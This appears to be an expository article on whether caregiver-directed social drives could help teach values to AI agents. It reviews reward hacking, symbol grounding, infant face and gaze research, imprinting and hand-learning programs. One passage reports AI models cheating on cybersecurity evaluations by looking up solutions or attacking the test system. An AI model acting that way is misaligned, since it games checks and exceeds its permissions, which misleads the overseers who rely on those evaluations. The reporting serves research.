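# Caregiver-directed drives as a starting point for teaching values to artificial agents

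## What the proposal is and what it must explain

A caregiver-directed drive is a learner's built-in disposition to attend to, stay near, copy or please whoever raises it. Human infants show such drives at birth or soon after, long before they know any of their society's norms, and they learn many of those norms from the people these drives draw them to. Some AI researchers have asked whether an artificial agent could also start with a few simple social dispositions rather than a finished list of values.

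A toddler reaches for a hot stove. A parent frowns and says no, and the toddler pulls back. For some weeks, the child leaves the stove alone only when the parent is in the room, and looks around before reaching. Some months later, the child leaves it alone even when nobody else is in the kitchen. The child has never been burned or given a set of rules, but somehow the parent's frown has become something the child cares about even when the parent is away.

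Engineers would like to get the same result in a machine. The general problem of learning from people what to aim for, when nobody has written it down in full, is called value learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026), a physicist turned AI safety researcher, asks what code a programmer should write to produce good social motives, and calls the question unsolved. He takes human social drives as a possible starting point for an answer.

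### Rewards, and how they go wrong

The usual way to give a learning machine a goal is reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, so that it collects more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward from what happens. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for a little less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number just below 1. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a programmer who wants an agent to find the shortest way out of a maze can give it a reward of −1 for every step. The agent receives only these rewards, and no one tells it which actions it should have taken.

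The method suits chess because a programmer can write down everything that matters: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A reward that comes only at the end is little help in choosing a move, so the program learns to predict the final result during the game and treats a rise in the prediction as a reward. It is harder to write a reward for decent behaviour in a kitchen. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, argues that an accurate reward function for complex settings is difficult and perhaps impossible to write. The notes retell the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food, his water and his daughter. This kind of failure is now called reward hacking, which means obtaining high measured reward without doing what the designer meant the reward to encourage.

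An error in the reward need not be large to cause bad behavior. Van Roy describes a toy world with three states: a waiting area, a halfway stage that gives the agent a reward of −1, and a goal that gives a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting area and usually spends a long time there. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and a full round takes 50 steps. Repeating the round then averages (100 − 1)/50, or about 2 per step, and no other policy does better. Now suppose the designer sees the halfway stage as a good sign and changes its reward to 5. Repeating the round now averages (100 + 5)/50, or about 2.1 per step, while staying at the halfway stage gives 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and by the designer's real wishes it gets −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

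Current language models show related behaviour. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the system that ran the test. The rate of cheating showed no clear trend with capability, and AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates ranging from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

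If writing down the reward function is so error-prone, the machine could instead try to infer a reward function that would explain what people do. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses the usual process of learning behaviour from a reward function. People seem to make this kind of inference about each other. In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes the principle that if someone chooses A over B, they think A is better than B. He suspects that even infants use it.

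In one common version for machines, a person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour. If the reward function gives the clips totals of R₁ and R₂, the person is modelled as picking the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)). Equal totals make the two choices equally likely, and a large gap makes the person nearly certain to pick the clip with the higher total. Training adjusts the reward function to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible.

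The problem is that people consider what comes next when they choose. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained an agent on human choices between clips, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. In Van Roy's interpretation, the fitted reward function gave credit for progress towards the key as if that progress were the goal.

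A toddler could make the same mistake when a parent frowns at them for reaching toward a stove. If the toddler learned only that frowns are bad, they would do best to wait until the parent left the room and then touch the stove.

### What counts as a caregiver-directed drive

Curiosity sends the toddler to the stove. A curious learner finds reward in anything new or surprising, regardless of who is around, and an agent with no other built-in drive could learn a great deal about kitchens without learning what anyone wants done in them. An essay in the magazine Asterisk lists play and exploration among the rewards that evolution built into brains, along with social bonding and mimicry. A child has both the exploratory and the social rewards, and they conflict at the stove.

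Caregiver-directed drives are the child's side of the bond with a parent. The parent's drive to care for the child gives the parent a reason to protect the child but does not make the parent adopt the child's norms. Proposals to build parental care into an AI are therefore a different idea, though some people find both attractive.

Another way of "raising" an AI needs no drives. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers rewrite a language model's training text as the experience of a single "I", who talks with a kind grandfather and meets simple ideas before difficult ones. Developers would put the right values in the text from the start, whereas a caregiver-directed drive contains no such values and only draws the agent towards somebody from whom it might learn them.

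### Five links

The stove story works only if the child picks out the caregiver, shares attention with that person, copies, judges whom to trust, and turns approval into lasting values. These steps can each fail in a different way.

A child sees many faces, including those on television, so something must single out the person whose frown should count. If it singles out the wrong thing, the child will have the wrong teacher even if every later step works perfectly. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) cites the well-known finding that goslings separated from their mother will attach themselves to boots and boxes, which shows how crude the selection can be.

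A frown also doesn't show what caused it. The parent may be frowning at the stove, at the spoon in the child's other hand or at a noise from the street, and the child can find out which only by following the parent's eyes. Without shared attention, the child correctly learns that something is wrong but not what, and may conclude that it is wrong to reach for things or to be in a kitchen.

Parents cannot show disapproval of every possible mistake. A child learns much of what it needs to know about stoves by watching a parent pick up a pan with a cloth and copying them. Without copying, the child would need at least one reward or punishment to learn each norm, and would not learn norms that the parent never thinks to enforce. Carruthers adds that much of what a culture hands down is opaque even to experts, so a learner who copied only what made sense would miss practices that work.

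A child who copies and pleases everybody ends up with the values of whoever is nearest, which might be an older cousin who thinks touching the stove would be funny. Judging whom to trust protects against this, though human judgement here is rough. Carruthers describes an indiscriminate bias towards copying prestigious people, which leads people to wear what famous athletes wear. A machine without any such filter would adopt the values of any user who praised it.

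The proposal must still explain how conduct learned in the occupied kitchen carries over to the empty one. Psychologists call this step internalization, which means coming to pursue a value without the outside reward or punishment that first taught it. An ordinary reinforcement learner does not do this. In a simulation in *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024), an agent learned to walk to a green square because a caregiver rewarded it for arriving. After the caregiver left, the agent's performance fell rapidly to zero unless it had also learned to predict the caregiver's reward and could supply that reward to itself. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that later training can still undo conduct an agent learned from people if that training rewards only finishing the task. In the model, when an agent keeps all its experience,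 the time needed to reverse its conduct grows in proportion to how much it has learned from people. An agent with limited memory is less resistant to this change.

### The symbol grounding problem

All of this takes for granted that a built-in drive can be about a caregiver. It is not obvious how it could be.

A genome can specify a crude detector. The superior colliculus, a visual centre separate from the visual cortex, detects motion, faces and threats before the child has learned what they are. A programmer can write a crude face detector in a few lines of code, for example by checking for two dark spots above a third.

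On Byrnes's account, a child builds the concept "caregiver" from patterns in what it sees and hears, and then from patterns among those patterns. The resulting concept is a pattern of activity in the cortex, and which cells take part depends on that child's history. "Approval" is even harder to identify, because it can come as a smile, a nod or a remark whose meaning depends on what was said before it.

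The drive ought to respond when the pattern for the concept "my parent disapproves of this" is active. The genome cannot specify this connection in advance, because it has no way to pick out a pattern that does not exist yet. To learn the connection, the child would need a correct answer to check each guess against. That answer would be a signal that fires when the parent disapproves, which is the signal that was missing in the first place. Programmers who train a neural network from scratch face the same problem, because the network's concepts form somewhere among its many adjustable numbers and carry no labels.

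This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the difficulty of connecting symbols in a thinking system to the things they stand for. Here, a built-in drive must be connected to concepts that the learner forms only later.

Byrnes's solution is to use the crude detector to train a second circuit. In his sketch of imprinting in goslings, a simple detector fires whenever something roughly mother-like is in view during a window 13 to 16 hours after hatching. Each time it fires, it trains the second circuit, which has access to everything the gosling is learning about the world, to respond to whatever is in view. When the window closes, the training stops permanently. The circuit now recognizes one particular mother, and because its output runs along a fixed line, an innate reward for staying close can use it. Byrnes says he has not read deeply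 on imprinting and means the sketch as practice. He has since proposed a fuller account for humans in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which combines detectors in the superior colliculus with supervised learning in the amygdala.

The same arrangement could lead a drive to respond to things very different from those that first triggered it. In Byrnes's theory, for example, a learned predictor of the innate laughter response explains how people who laughed at tickling as babies come to laugh at a remark about a colleague as adults.

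A learner's concepts keep changing after the training window closes, so a frozen circuit may slowly lose its target, as a reader of the gosling post pointed out in the comments. Byrnes considered letting the circuit update itself by treating anything it classified as the mother with 95% confidence as certainly the mother. He thought this might keep the circuit on target, or the circuit might drift until it responded to patterns in noise. Losing the target may hardly matter for a gosling, which needs its mother for a limited time, but an AI that keeps learning for years would be more exposed to the problem.

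The difficulty of the problem for infants also depends on whether the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, which is disputed in psychology. Byrnes assumes that it does. Carruthers defends an inborn faculty for representing other people's mental states. If he is right, some of the symbols have inborn connections, which would make the infant's task easier, but a programmer would still have to build the faculty.

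### Innate, useful, good

Different evidence is needed to show that a disposition is innate, that it helps the learner learn, and that it makes the learner good. Discussions of the proposal often conflate these three claims.

By "innate" Carruthers means "unlearned". He looks for knowledge that appears early in infancy, is found in all human groups and would have been useful to our ancestors. Unlearned dispositions can still change, and his example is bitter tastes, which infants dislike from the start but adults can come to enjoy. Innateness matters less to an engineer, who can install whatever disposition seems useful. But infants can provide evidence that a small starting set is enough, and to use that evidence it helps to know what the set contains.

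Comparing learners that have a disposition with learners that lack it shows whether the disposition helps learning. The answer need not depend on where the disposition came from. A baby who learned to follow other people's eyes, because interesting things tend to be where people look, could benefit from the habit as much as a baby born with it.

The argument is weakest on whether the values an agent learns would be good. Carruthers describes an inborn "norm psychology" that finds the norms of the group, stores them and makes people want to keep them for their own sake. He notes that it can sustain child sacrifice and female genital cutting as well as rules against murder and theft. Brennan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for artificial agents: a badly designed or manipulated environment can socialize an agent towards bad conduct as effectively as a good one can towards good conduct.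 The toddler at the stove, with the same drives, would learn to lie to visitors in a household that approved of it. Some of the drives themselves are also not worth having. Byrnes, who has studied human social instincts for years, would leave status-seeking and bloodlust out of any machine. He warns that even the kinder drives may produce different behaviour in an agent that did not grow up in a human body and culture, at human speed.

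## Picking out people: newborn biases, imprinting and built-in detectors

Newborn babies look longer at faces than at most other things, although they have seen very few faces. Psychologists measure this with a preferential-looking test, in which they show a baby two pictures side by side and film where the baby looks. In a simple version, one picture has two dark blobs above a third on an oval background, like eyes and a mouth, and the other is the same picture upside down. Newborns tend to look longer at the upright one. A social-attention prior is a built-in bias of this kind, towards faces, voices, hands or gaze, that a learner has before it knows what they mean.

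### What newborns prefer

Di Giorgio, Frasnelli and colleagues (2016), in *Difference in Visual Social Predispositions Between Newborns at Low- and High-risk*, gave the test in babies' homes, using four pairs of images. One pair showed an upright and an inverted face pattern, and another showed a face looking at the baby and a face looking away. The other two compared biological motion, the way an animal's body moves when it walks, with random motion and with the motion of a rigid shape. Earlier studies had found that typical newborns prefer the upright pattern, the direct gaze and the biological motion.

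The study compared 17 newborns at low familial risk of autism with 13 at high risk, who had an older sibling with a diagnosis. The high-risk babies looked longer at the inverted face and the random motion than the low-risk babies did. This comes close to comparing learners with and without a social-attention prior, but it is weak evidence that the prior matters for later development, because the high-risk group was small and nobody yet knew which of those babies would turn out to be autistic. An earlier study also found that two-month-olds who later received a diagnosis looked at people's eyes as much as other infants did. Di Giorgio and colleagues reply that two months is too late to see the newborn mechanism, because the cortex has begun to take over by then.

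A general preference for faces does not single out a parent, but voices help, and babies start learning them before birth. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (Reynolds and Roth, 2018) reviews experiments in which newborns preferred particular sounds they had heard in the womb, and preferred their mother's language to a foreign one. In another experiment, 45-hour-old babies who had spent only about four hours with their mother looked longer at her face than at a stranger's. The mother's voice seems to be part of the reason, because newborns preferred her face only if they had heard her speak since birth. Experience continues to shape these preferences. At three to four months, most infants prefer women's faces, but those raised mainly by men prefer men's.

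Experience might also explain the preference for faces in general, since most babies in these experiments were hours or days old and had already seen some faces. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, therefore tested newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face, alongside human newborns. Both species saw the same images, a human face and a patch of structured noise with similar colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. The chicks, in a runway with one image at each end, tended to approach the face and stay near it. The babies turned towards the face more and looked at it for longer.

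The chicks' bias is very broad. In earlier experiments, chicks liked a stuffed duck or polecat as much as a stuffed hen, and a hen's head on a rotating box as much as the whole bird. Chicks also liked moving dots that traced a walking cat as much as dots that traced a walking hen, and preferred either to dots that did not move like an animal. This hardly matters in a nest, because the animals a chick sees first are nearly always its mother and siblings.

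### A crude detector that supplies the examples

The psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that two mechanisms produce these results. The first, CONSPEC, is an unlearned detector below the cortex that turns the baby's eyes towards anything with three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background. It cannot tell one person from another, or even a human from a monkey, but it ensures that the baby sees many faces while the cortex is learning. The second, CONLERN, learns the details of those faces and comes to recognize individuals. CONSPEC is a bootstrap, a simple built-in mechanism that lets a learner acquire something far more complex. The gosling sketch in the previous section has the same structure.

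One piece of evidence for CONSPEC is that newborns prefer face patterns only when the patterns appear in the outer part of an eye's field of view. That part sends more of its signal to the visual pathway below the cortex.

Newborns and six-month-olds prefer faces, but many infants in between do not. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* (Libertus, Landa and Haworth, 2017) lists ten results from infants aged one to three months who saw still images, and eight show no preference for faces. On the two-process account, the preference disappears at about four to six weeks because CONSPEC and CONLERN are competing for control, and it returns at about two months, when the cortex has taken over.

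The timing does not fit well, since most of the studies with still images find no preference at three months either. Movement also matters. In one study, two- and three-month-olds preferred moving face patterns but not still ones. Libertus and colleagues found something similar in 54 children tested at ages from 3 to 36 months. They scored each child by the percentage of looking time on the face minus the percentage on an object. The 14 three-month-olds averaged 35 points in favour of the face with video and 22 with photographs, but the photograph scores varied so much that the preference could have been chance. Very young infants are also hard to test, because their state changes from minute to minute. The dip is probably real for still pictures, but an infant at home sees moving faces and may never lose interest in them.

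The preference fades in the second year. By 18 months the children in this sample looked at the toy about as much as the face, and an earlier study found that toddlers increasingly watch people's hands. A social-attention prior may therefore need to dominate for only some months, until the learner knows enough to look for other things.

Other psychologists doubt that babies have a face detector. Newborns like patterns with more in the top half than the bottom, and some top-heavy patterns hold their attention better than a schematic face does. Reynolds and Roth favour a model in which infants look at whatever produces the closest match between the images in their two eyes. Faces produce a close match because the eyes on a face are about as far apart as the infant's own. When researchers ran the model on a humanoid robot, the robot's looking behaviour resembled that of newborns in earlier experiments,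 but it did not reproduce their preference for upright over inverted faces. This is encouraging for engineers because it suggests that the layout of two cameras could produce a face bias without a stored template. Such a bias would be fragile, though, since a robot with its cameras further apart might prefer something else.

### Bonding with whatever is there

Chicks in laboratories readily imprint on a red box, just as some goslings attach themselves to boots. *A comparative evaluation of the role of olfaction in attachment* contrasts imprinting with attachment, which forms more slowly and over several longer periods.

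A chick that first imprints on the wrong object can sometimes change its preference. Rosa Salva and colleagues describe an experiment in which chicks that had imprinted on a red box shifted their preference to a stuffed fowl after spending time with it. Chicks that met the fowl first did not shift to the box. The bias towards animal-like heads apparently works alongside the learned preference, and it can emerge some hours after hatching, once the chick has moved about or a person has handled it. It gives the chick another chance to imprint on a hen that turns up late, but it would not help the chick tell a hen from a predator such as a polecat.

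Rat pups are born blind and deaf, so they find their mother by smell. They have to learn the smell, because it changes with her diet. *Early Life Trauma and Attachment* (Rincón-Cortés and Sullivan, 2014) reviews experiments in which pups smelled peppermint while receiving an electric shock of 0.5 milliamps. Older rats learn to avoid a smell that comes with a shock, but pups in their first nine days learn to approach it. The pups seem to feel the pain, since they cry out. Afterwards the peppermint works like the mother's smell, drawing the pups towards her and helping them attach to the nipple.

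*Good memories of bad events in infancy* (2000), which reported this reversal between younger and older pups, offers an evolutionary reason. A helpless infant that does not bond with its caregiver is less likely to survive, even if the caregiver is abusive. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* points out that ordinary rat mothers also hurt their pups, handling them roughly and trampling them when entering and leaving the nest. A pup that learned to avoid every smell that came with pain might soon avoid its mother.

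A stress hormone, corticosterone, controls the change. Young pups release little of it when shocked, and without it the amygdala, a brain region older rats use to learn fear, does not take part in the learning. Young pups learned to avoid the smell when researchers gave them extra corticosterone before the shocks, but 12-day-old pups learned to approach it when researchers removed their adrenal glands, which make the hormone. In pups just past the early period, the mother's presence can have the same effect as removing the glands, because it reduces the amount of hormone they release. Low corticosterone keeps a pup attached through rough handling, but it also prevents the pup from learning that a caregiver is dangerous. Pups that had these shocks, or an abusive mother, later showed depression-like behaviour.

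Children may have a milder form of this. Nursery World's *What research tells us (the science bit)* describes an experiment in which children learned that one shape came with an unpleasant sound and another with silence, then chose between two doors marked with the shapes. Children who had learned alone consistently chose the silent shape, while those whose parent had been with them modestly preferred the shape paired with the sound. The result resembles the one in rats but does not show that the same mechanism is responsible.

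A drive like the pup's would attach a machine to whoever was present during its early training, and would keep it attached however that person behaved. This could be useful if the developers controlled who was present, but it would be dangerous if somebody stole the machine before that period ended.

### Agents that imprint out of curiosity

Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, produced imprinting in simulated agents that had no face detector and no reward for staying near others. The agents' only positive reward was for curiosity. A neural network reduces each camera image to a set of features, x. A second network, f, uses x and the agent's next action, a, to predict the features of the next image. The reward is the prediction error, the squared difference between f(x, a) and the features that actually follow. The agent therefore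 earns the most reward where its predictions fail, and in a plain white room the least predictable thing is another moving body.

In one experiment, each agent grew up alone with one object that changed its movement at random every ten steps. The researchers then placed the agent between this object and another of a different colour or shape. For every object they tried, the agents spent more than half their time with the familiar one. In another experiment, ten agents grew up together in a fenced field with grass and trees in view, and ten others grew up without companions. When the researchers later put each set of ten in the field, the agents that had grown up together gathered in groups, while the others largely ignored one another. *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning* reports imprinting from the same combination of curiosity and reinforcement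 learning.

An agent drawn to the unpredictable ends up preferring the familiar only because its learning stops. During training, it acquires the habit of approaching its companion, and the researchers then freeze that habit. If learning continued, the agent would go on looking for whatever it could not yet predict.

These experiments weaken the case for building in a drive to stay near a caregiver, since curiosity and a well-timed window for learning can produce the same behaviour. But the results depend on the nursery containing nothing more interesting than the caregiver, and in a home a television or a dog might be less predictable. The agents also only approached something, and their reward gave them no reason to seek its approval. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) proposes comparing such agents with real animals by raising chicks and machines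 in matching chambers with one virtual object and measuring how well they recognize it from new angles.

### Learning to see hands

An infant who can find a parent's face must also notice the parent's hands to work out what the parent is doing. Hands are hard to learn to recognize because they are small, constantly change shape and rarely stand out in a scene. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program that learns to find hands in video without human labels.

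The program starts with a detector for what they call "mover" events, in which a moving part of the image touches a still part and makes it move or change. It divides each frame into cells of 30 by 30 pixels and registers an event in a cell when four things happen in order:

1. The cell is stable for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the cell and then leaves it within one second.
3. The cell is stable again for at least two seconds.
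4. The cell looks different from how it looked before.

A hand picking up a cup meets all four conditions, because motion enters the cell, motion leaves it and the cup is gone. A person walking past does not meet them all, because the cell looks the same afterwards. The detector works without any concept of a hand, a cup or even an object.

The researchers used 30 videos, about 65 minutes in total, of people walking, gesturing and moving things around on tables. Of 2,500 image patches around mover events, 64.7% showed hands. Among the 2,500 best patches from other cues, the share showing hands was 0.5% for a model of what catches the eye, 0.2% for a general object detector, and 1.8% for a method for finding image features typical of people. Motion alone did better, at 16.8%, but most moving patches in a video of people are not hands.

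The program then trains a classifier, using patches around mover events as examples of hands and nearby patches as examples of everything else. Of the patches this first classifier labels as hands, 97% are hands (its precision), but it finds only 2% of the hands in the videos (its recall). It is more accurate than its training examples, probably because hands resemble one another while the mislabeled patches are all different. It misses most hands because its training examples mostly show hands grasping something.

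Two further steps raise recall. When the classifier finds a hand, the program follows it for up to two seconds as it turns and opens, and adds the new views to the examples. The program also learns how a hand connects to a face through the arm and shoulder. This lets it recognize a hand in an unfamiliar shape at the end of an arm in a familiar position, and the new shape then helps it find hands on arms in unfamiliar positions. After three rounds, the program does nearly as well as it does when people label every hand.

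Infants could also learn about hands by watching their own, so the researchers trained a detector on videos from a camera worn near the head. The detector reached about 15% precision on other people's freely moving hands, at the same 2% recall.

The program can also use mover events to learn to tell where people are looking, because people usually look at an object as they take hold of it. At the start of each event, the program finds the person's face with a ready-made face detector and records the direction from the face to the event as the direction of gaze. Given a new face, it finds the ten most similar faces in its records and averages their directions, giving the closest matches more weight. On people it had not seen before, it was nearly as accurate as two human observers. The test somewhat favored the program because it excluded faces that the detector missed or that both observers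 misjudged by more than 30 degrees. Infants may also learn to follow gaze because it leads them to interesting things, but the program learns without that reward.

The program shows that a very small starting mechanism can be enough, at least when the camera is still and the actors are moving things on a table. An infant's view is much less tidy. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn early on to notice them.

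Once a learner has a concept like this, it can learn others more easily. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) trained two neural networks to predict where an actor would go next. The networks received three pictures in which an actor interacted with one of two objects, and the objects then swapped places. A living actor, such as a person or an animal, would follow the object, while a lifeless one, such as a suitcase, would return to the same place. One network also received a label marking each actor as animate or inanimate, without being told what the label meant. With 320 training examples, it reached perfect accuracy, while the other network reached about 80%. With four times as much data, the network without the label reached 87%. After further training on a version with new actors, the network without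 the label reached 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and the network with the label was again perfect.

The comparison is rather one-sided, because the correct answer depends on the very fact that the label provides. The network without the label could have worked out which actors were alive from their behavior, but it mostly failed to. The experiment shows how much an early concept helps a learner that already has it, but not how the learner could get it, since the researchers supplied the labels, which were always right.

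### When the wrong thing fits the detector

About a third of the patches around mover events did not show hands, but the program still worked because those mistakes had little in common. It would probably fail if the same mistake kept recurring. Ullman and colleagues similarly suggest that if monkeys grew up watching an artificial device move objects, the brain regions that respond to hands might come to respond to the device as well. They also expect that infants who saw enough of such a device would begin to treat it like a hand.

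A robot that learned this way in a kitchen with a mechanical arm might therefore count the arm as a hand, and the error would affect whatever it learned next. Suppose a wind-up toy knocks over a block while a parent is looking at a phone. The detector registers a mover event at the block, and the program records the parent's face as looking at the block. If this happened often, the robot would misjudge where people were looking, and so what they were frowning at. A wrong label would cause a similar error in Treger and Ullman's experiment, where a network that classified a suitcase as a living thing would also attribute goals to it.

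More training does not fix this kind of error if all the examples come through the same detector, so the learner needs another source of evidence. For a chick that has imprinted on a box, a separate bias towards animal-like heads provides it. The hand program can similarly use what it has learned about bodies, because a mechanical gripper is not normally attached to an arm that leads to a face. But the program learns what bodies look like partly from the hands it has already found, so if grippers were common enough in the early examples, it could learn to treat them as parts of bodies too.

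## Sharing attention: how gaze following is learned and what it teaches

Once a child has picked out the parent, it still has to work out what the parent is frowning at. The simplest way is to look where the parent is looking, which psychologists call gaze following. Gaze following is one part of joint attention, in which two individuals attend to the same thing. In a stricter sense, each also knows the other is attending to it. A baby who glances at the stove because a parent's head turned that way has joint attention only in the looser sense.

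### The first eighteen months

At about three months, babies sometimes turn their eyes the same way as an adult's turning head, provided the object is already in view. Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006) suspect in *Gaze following* that these babies are mostly tracking the movement. By about nine months, babies can follow a head that is already turned and no longer moving, but they make little use of the eyes. They start using the eyes more between 12 and 14 months, and by 18 months they reliably follow eye movements alone. They also get better at finding the right object, learning first to ignore distractions along the way and later to look for things behind themselves.

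Pointing is easier to follow than a glance because an outstretched arm is large and moves a lot, and adults seldom point unless there is something worth seeing. Between five and ten months, infants are far more likely to follow a parent's point than a parent's gaze. Older infants point things out themselves. Researchers therefore distinguish responding to joint attention (following someone's gaze or gesture), which usually comes first, from initiating it (directing someone else's attention).

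The bond with the parent seems to matter too. *Social and emotional contexts predict the development of gaze following* reports that six-month-olds with a secure attachment to their mother followed gaze more often than those without one. At ten months, infants followed gaze more if their mothers had few symptoms of postpartum depression. These correlations do not show that attachment causes gaze following, but we would expect them if a drive to stay close to a caregiver gives an infant more practice.

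*A Unified Account of Gaze Following* (Jasso, Triesch and colleagues, 2012) describes the classic test, which dates from 1975. An experimenter sat facing an infant, caught its attention and turned left or right as if looking at something. From eight to ten months, infants turned the same way more often than chance. Researchers now often use a screen with an eye-tracker and give each infant a difference score, (c − i)/(c + i), where c is the number of trials in which the infant's first look from the face goes to the object the adult is looking at, and i is the number in which it goes to the other object. An infant with four correct first looks and two incorrect ones scores (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33, and an infant who looks at random should average zero. A high score does not show that the infant knows the adult is looking at anything, because the score only measures where the infant's eyes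 went.

### Do babies expect to be taught?

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think babies are born ready to be taught. Their theory, natural pedagogy, starts from ostensive cues, which are signals that a message is meant for the listener. These include eye contact, the high, swooping speech that adults use with babies, and responding in turn to a baby's noises. According to the theory, such a cue leads an infant to expect information and to look for whatever the adult is referring to. If so, young infants should follow gaze only after an ostensive cue.

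*Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals* (Senju and Csibra, 2008) tested this with two groups of ten six-month-olds. The infants watched videos of a woman sitting behind a table with a toy on either side of her. She began by looking down. For one group, she then looked up into the camera and raised her eyebrows. For the other, she kept looking down while a colourful moving cartoon covered her head for the same two seconds. In both videos, she then turned to one of the toys and looked at it for five seconds. The infants who had seen eye contact followed her gaze and those who had seen the cartoon did not, although both groups had looked at her head for about the same length of time.

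In a second experiment, every infant saw the cartoon version and heard a woman say "Hello". Infants followed the gaze if she said it the way people talk to babies, but not if she said it in the flat tone adults use with one another.

The cartoon may have been a poor comparison, since it hid the woman's face and then suddenly vanished. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) replaced it with a shiver, which is striking but not communicative. Their actor made small, rapid head movements while still looking down. The 22 six-month-olds followed her gaze after the shiver as well as after eye contact, but not when she simply looked down and then turned. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that eye contact leads infants to follow gaze because it draws attention to the person, and that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false.

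In their reply, *For the record*, Csibra, Hernik and colleagues, including Senju, found several faults in this experiment. A wrong formula had more than doubled the effect sizes. The shivering result was significant only because Szufnarowska and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than the usual two-tailed test. Each infant saw every condition, so eye contact in one trial could have affected the next. The infants also looked at the actor's face for at least a quarter of a second less when she gave no cue, so they may have missed the turn of her head. Csibra and colleagues also argued that it is circular to explain gaze following by saying that attention-grabbing actions raise attention, unless attention is measured separately.

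The same group repeated the comparison in 2018 with 94 six-month-olds, each of whom saw only one condition, which removes the worry about one trial affecting the next. This time the infants followed gaze after eye contact, after shivering and with no cue. However, a study in Vanuatu, where parents and infants spend less time face to face, replicated the original finding in infants aged five to seven months.

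Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, points to another difference between the original conditions. The woman turned her head from facing forward after eye contact, but from a bowed position after the cartoon, a movement that may be harder to track. Infants could track that movement in the "Hello" experiment, at least with the help of a friendly voice. Heyes also cites an experiment in which seven-month-olds followed the gaze of adults with neutral faces more than that of adults who looked happy or sad. An adult showing emotion is, if anything, more likely to be trying to communicate, but the expression may distract the infant from the head turn. Adult dogs show much the same effects as the infants in the 2008 experiment. Heyes concludes that infants start with general dispositions for bonding and social learning, and learn from the people around them that a glance after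 eye contact is especially worth following.

*Learning Process of Gaze Following* (Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura, 2020) offers a partial reconciliation. It draws on an experiment with ten-month-olds in which eye contact raised heart rate, and a higher heart rate predicted gaze following both with and without eye contact. Heart rate is the kind of separate measure that Csibra and colleagues had asked for. In the paper's simulation, communicative cues speed up learning by raising general arousal. Once the simulated infant has learned to follow gaze, it does so about 75% of the time with or without a cue. This could explain why experiments on infants with different amounts of practice disagree, though the simulation assumes that following gaze is always rewarded.

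Six-month-olds seem to follow gaze even when nobody is addressing them, contrary to the strong form of natural pedagogy. Eye contact and baby talk probably still help in many settings. An engineer could therefore expect some benefit from giving a robot a way to detect when someone is addressing it, but the robot might learn to follow gaze without one.

### A simulated infant that learns to follow gaze

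Triesch and colleagues tried to find out how little an infant needs to learn gaze following. They propose a "Basic Set" of four ingredients: a preference for looking at certain things, including faces; habituation, which makes things less rewarding the longer the infant looks at them; learning from reward; and a caregiver who tends to look at things the infant finds interesting. Their simulated infant has no concept of minds, communication or even looking.

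The infant and the caregiver sit facing each other, with ten places around them. One place contains an interesting object, the target, which moves to a new place every few steps of about a quarter of a second each. Each time the target moves, the caregiver looks at its new place with probability 0.75 and otherwise looks somewhere else at random. The infant gets a reward of 1 for looking at the target or the caregiver's face and 0 for looking at an empty place. Habituation multiplies this reward by e^(−βt), where t is how long the infant has been looking and β sets how fast it gets bored. The reward recovers when the infant looks away.

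At each step the infant decides whether to keep looking at the same thing and, if not, where to look next. It can see which way the caregiver's head is turned only while it is looking at the caregiver. For each state s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward it can expect, counting later rewards for less. After each action it computes an error:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

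Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is 0.8. It then adds αδ to Q(s, a), where the learning rate α is 0.0025. Suppose all the estimates are still zero, the caregiver's head points to place 4, and the infant happens to look there and finds the target. The error δ is 1, so the estimate for looking at place 4 when the head points that way rises from 0 to 0.0025. If the place had been empty, the estimate would have stayed at zero. The infant mostly chooses actions with high estimates but sometimes tries others, which is how it first makes such discoveries.

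The simulated infant first learns to look back and forth between the caregiver and other places. Gaze following then develops slowly, as the infant learns which place goes with each position of the caregiver's head.

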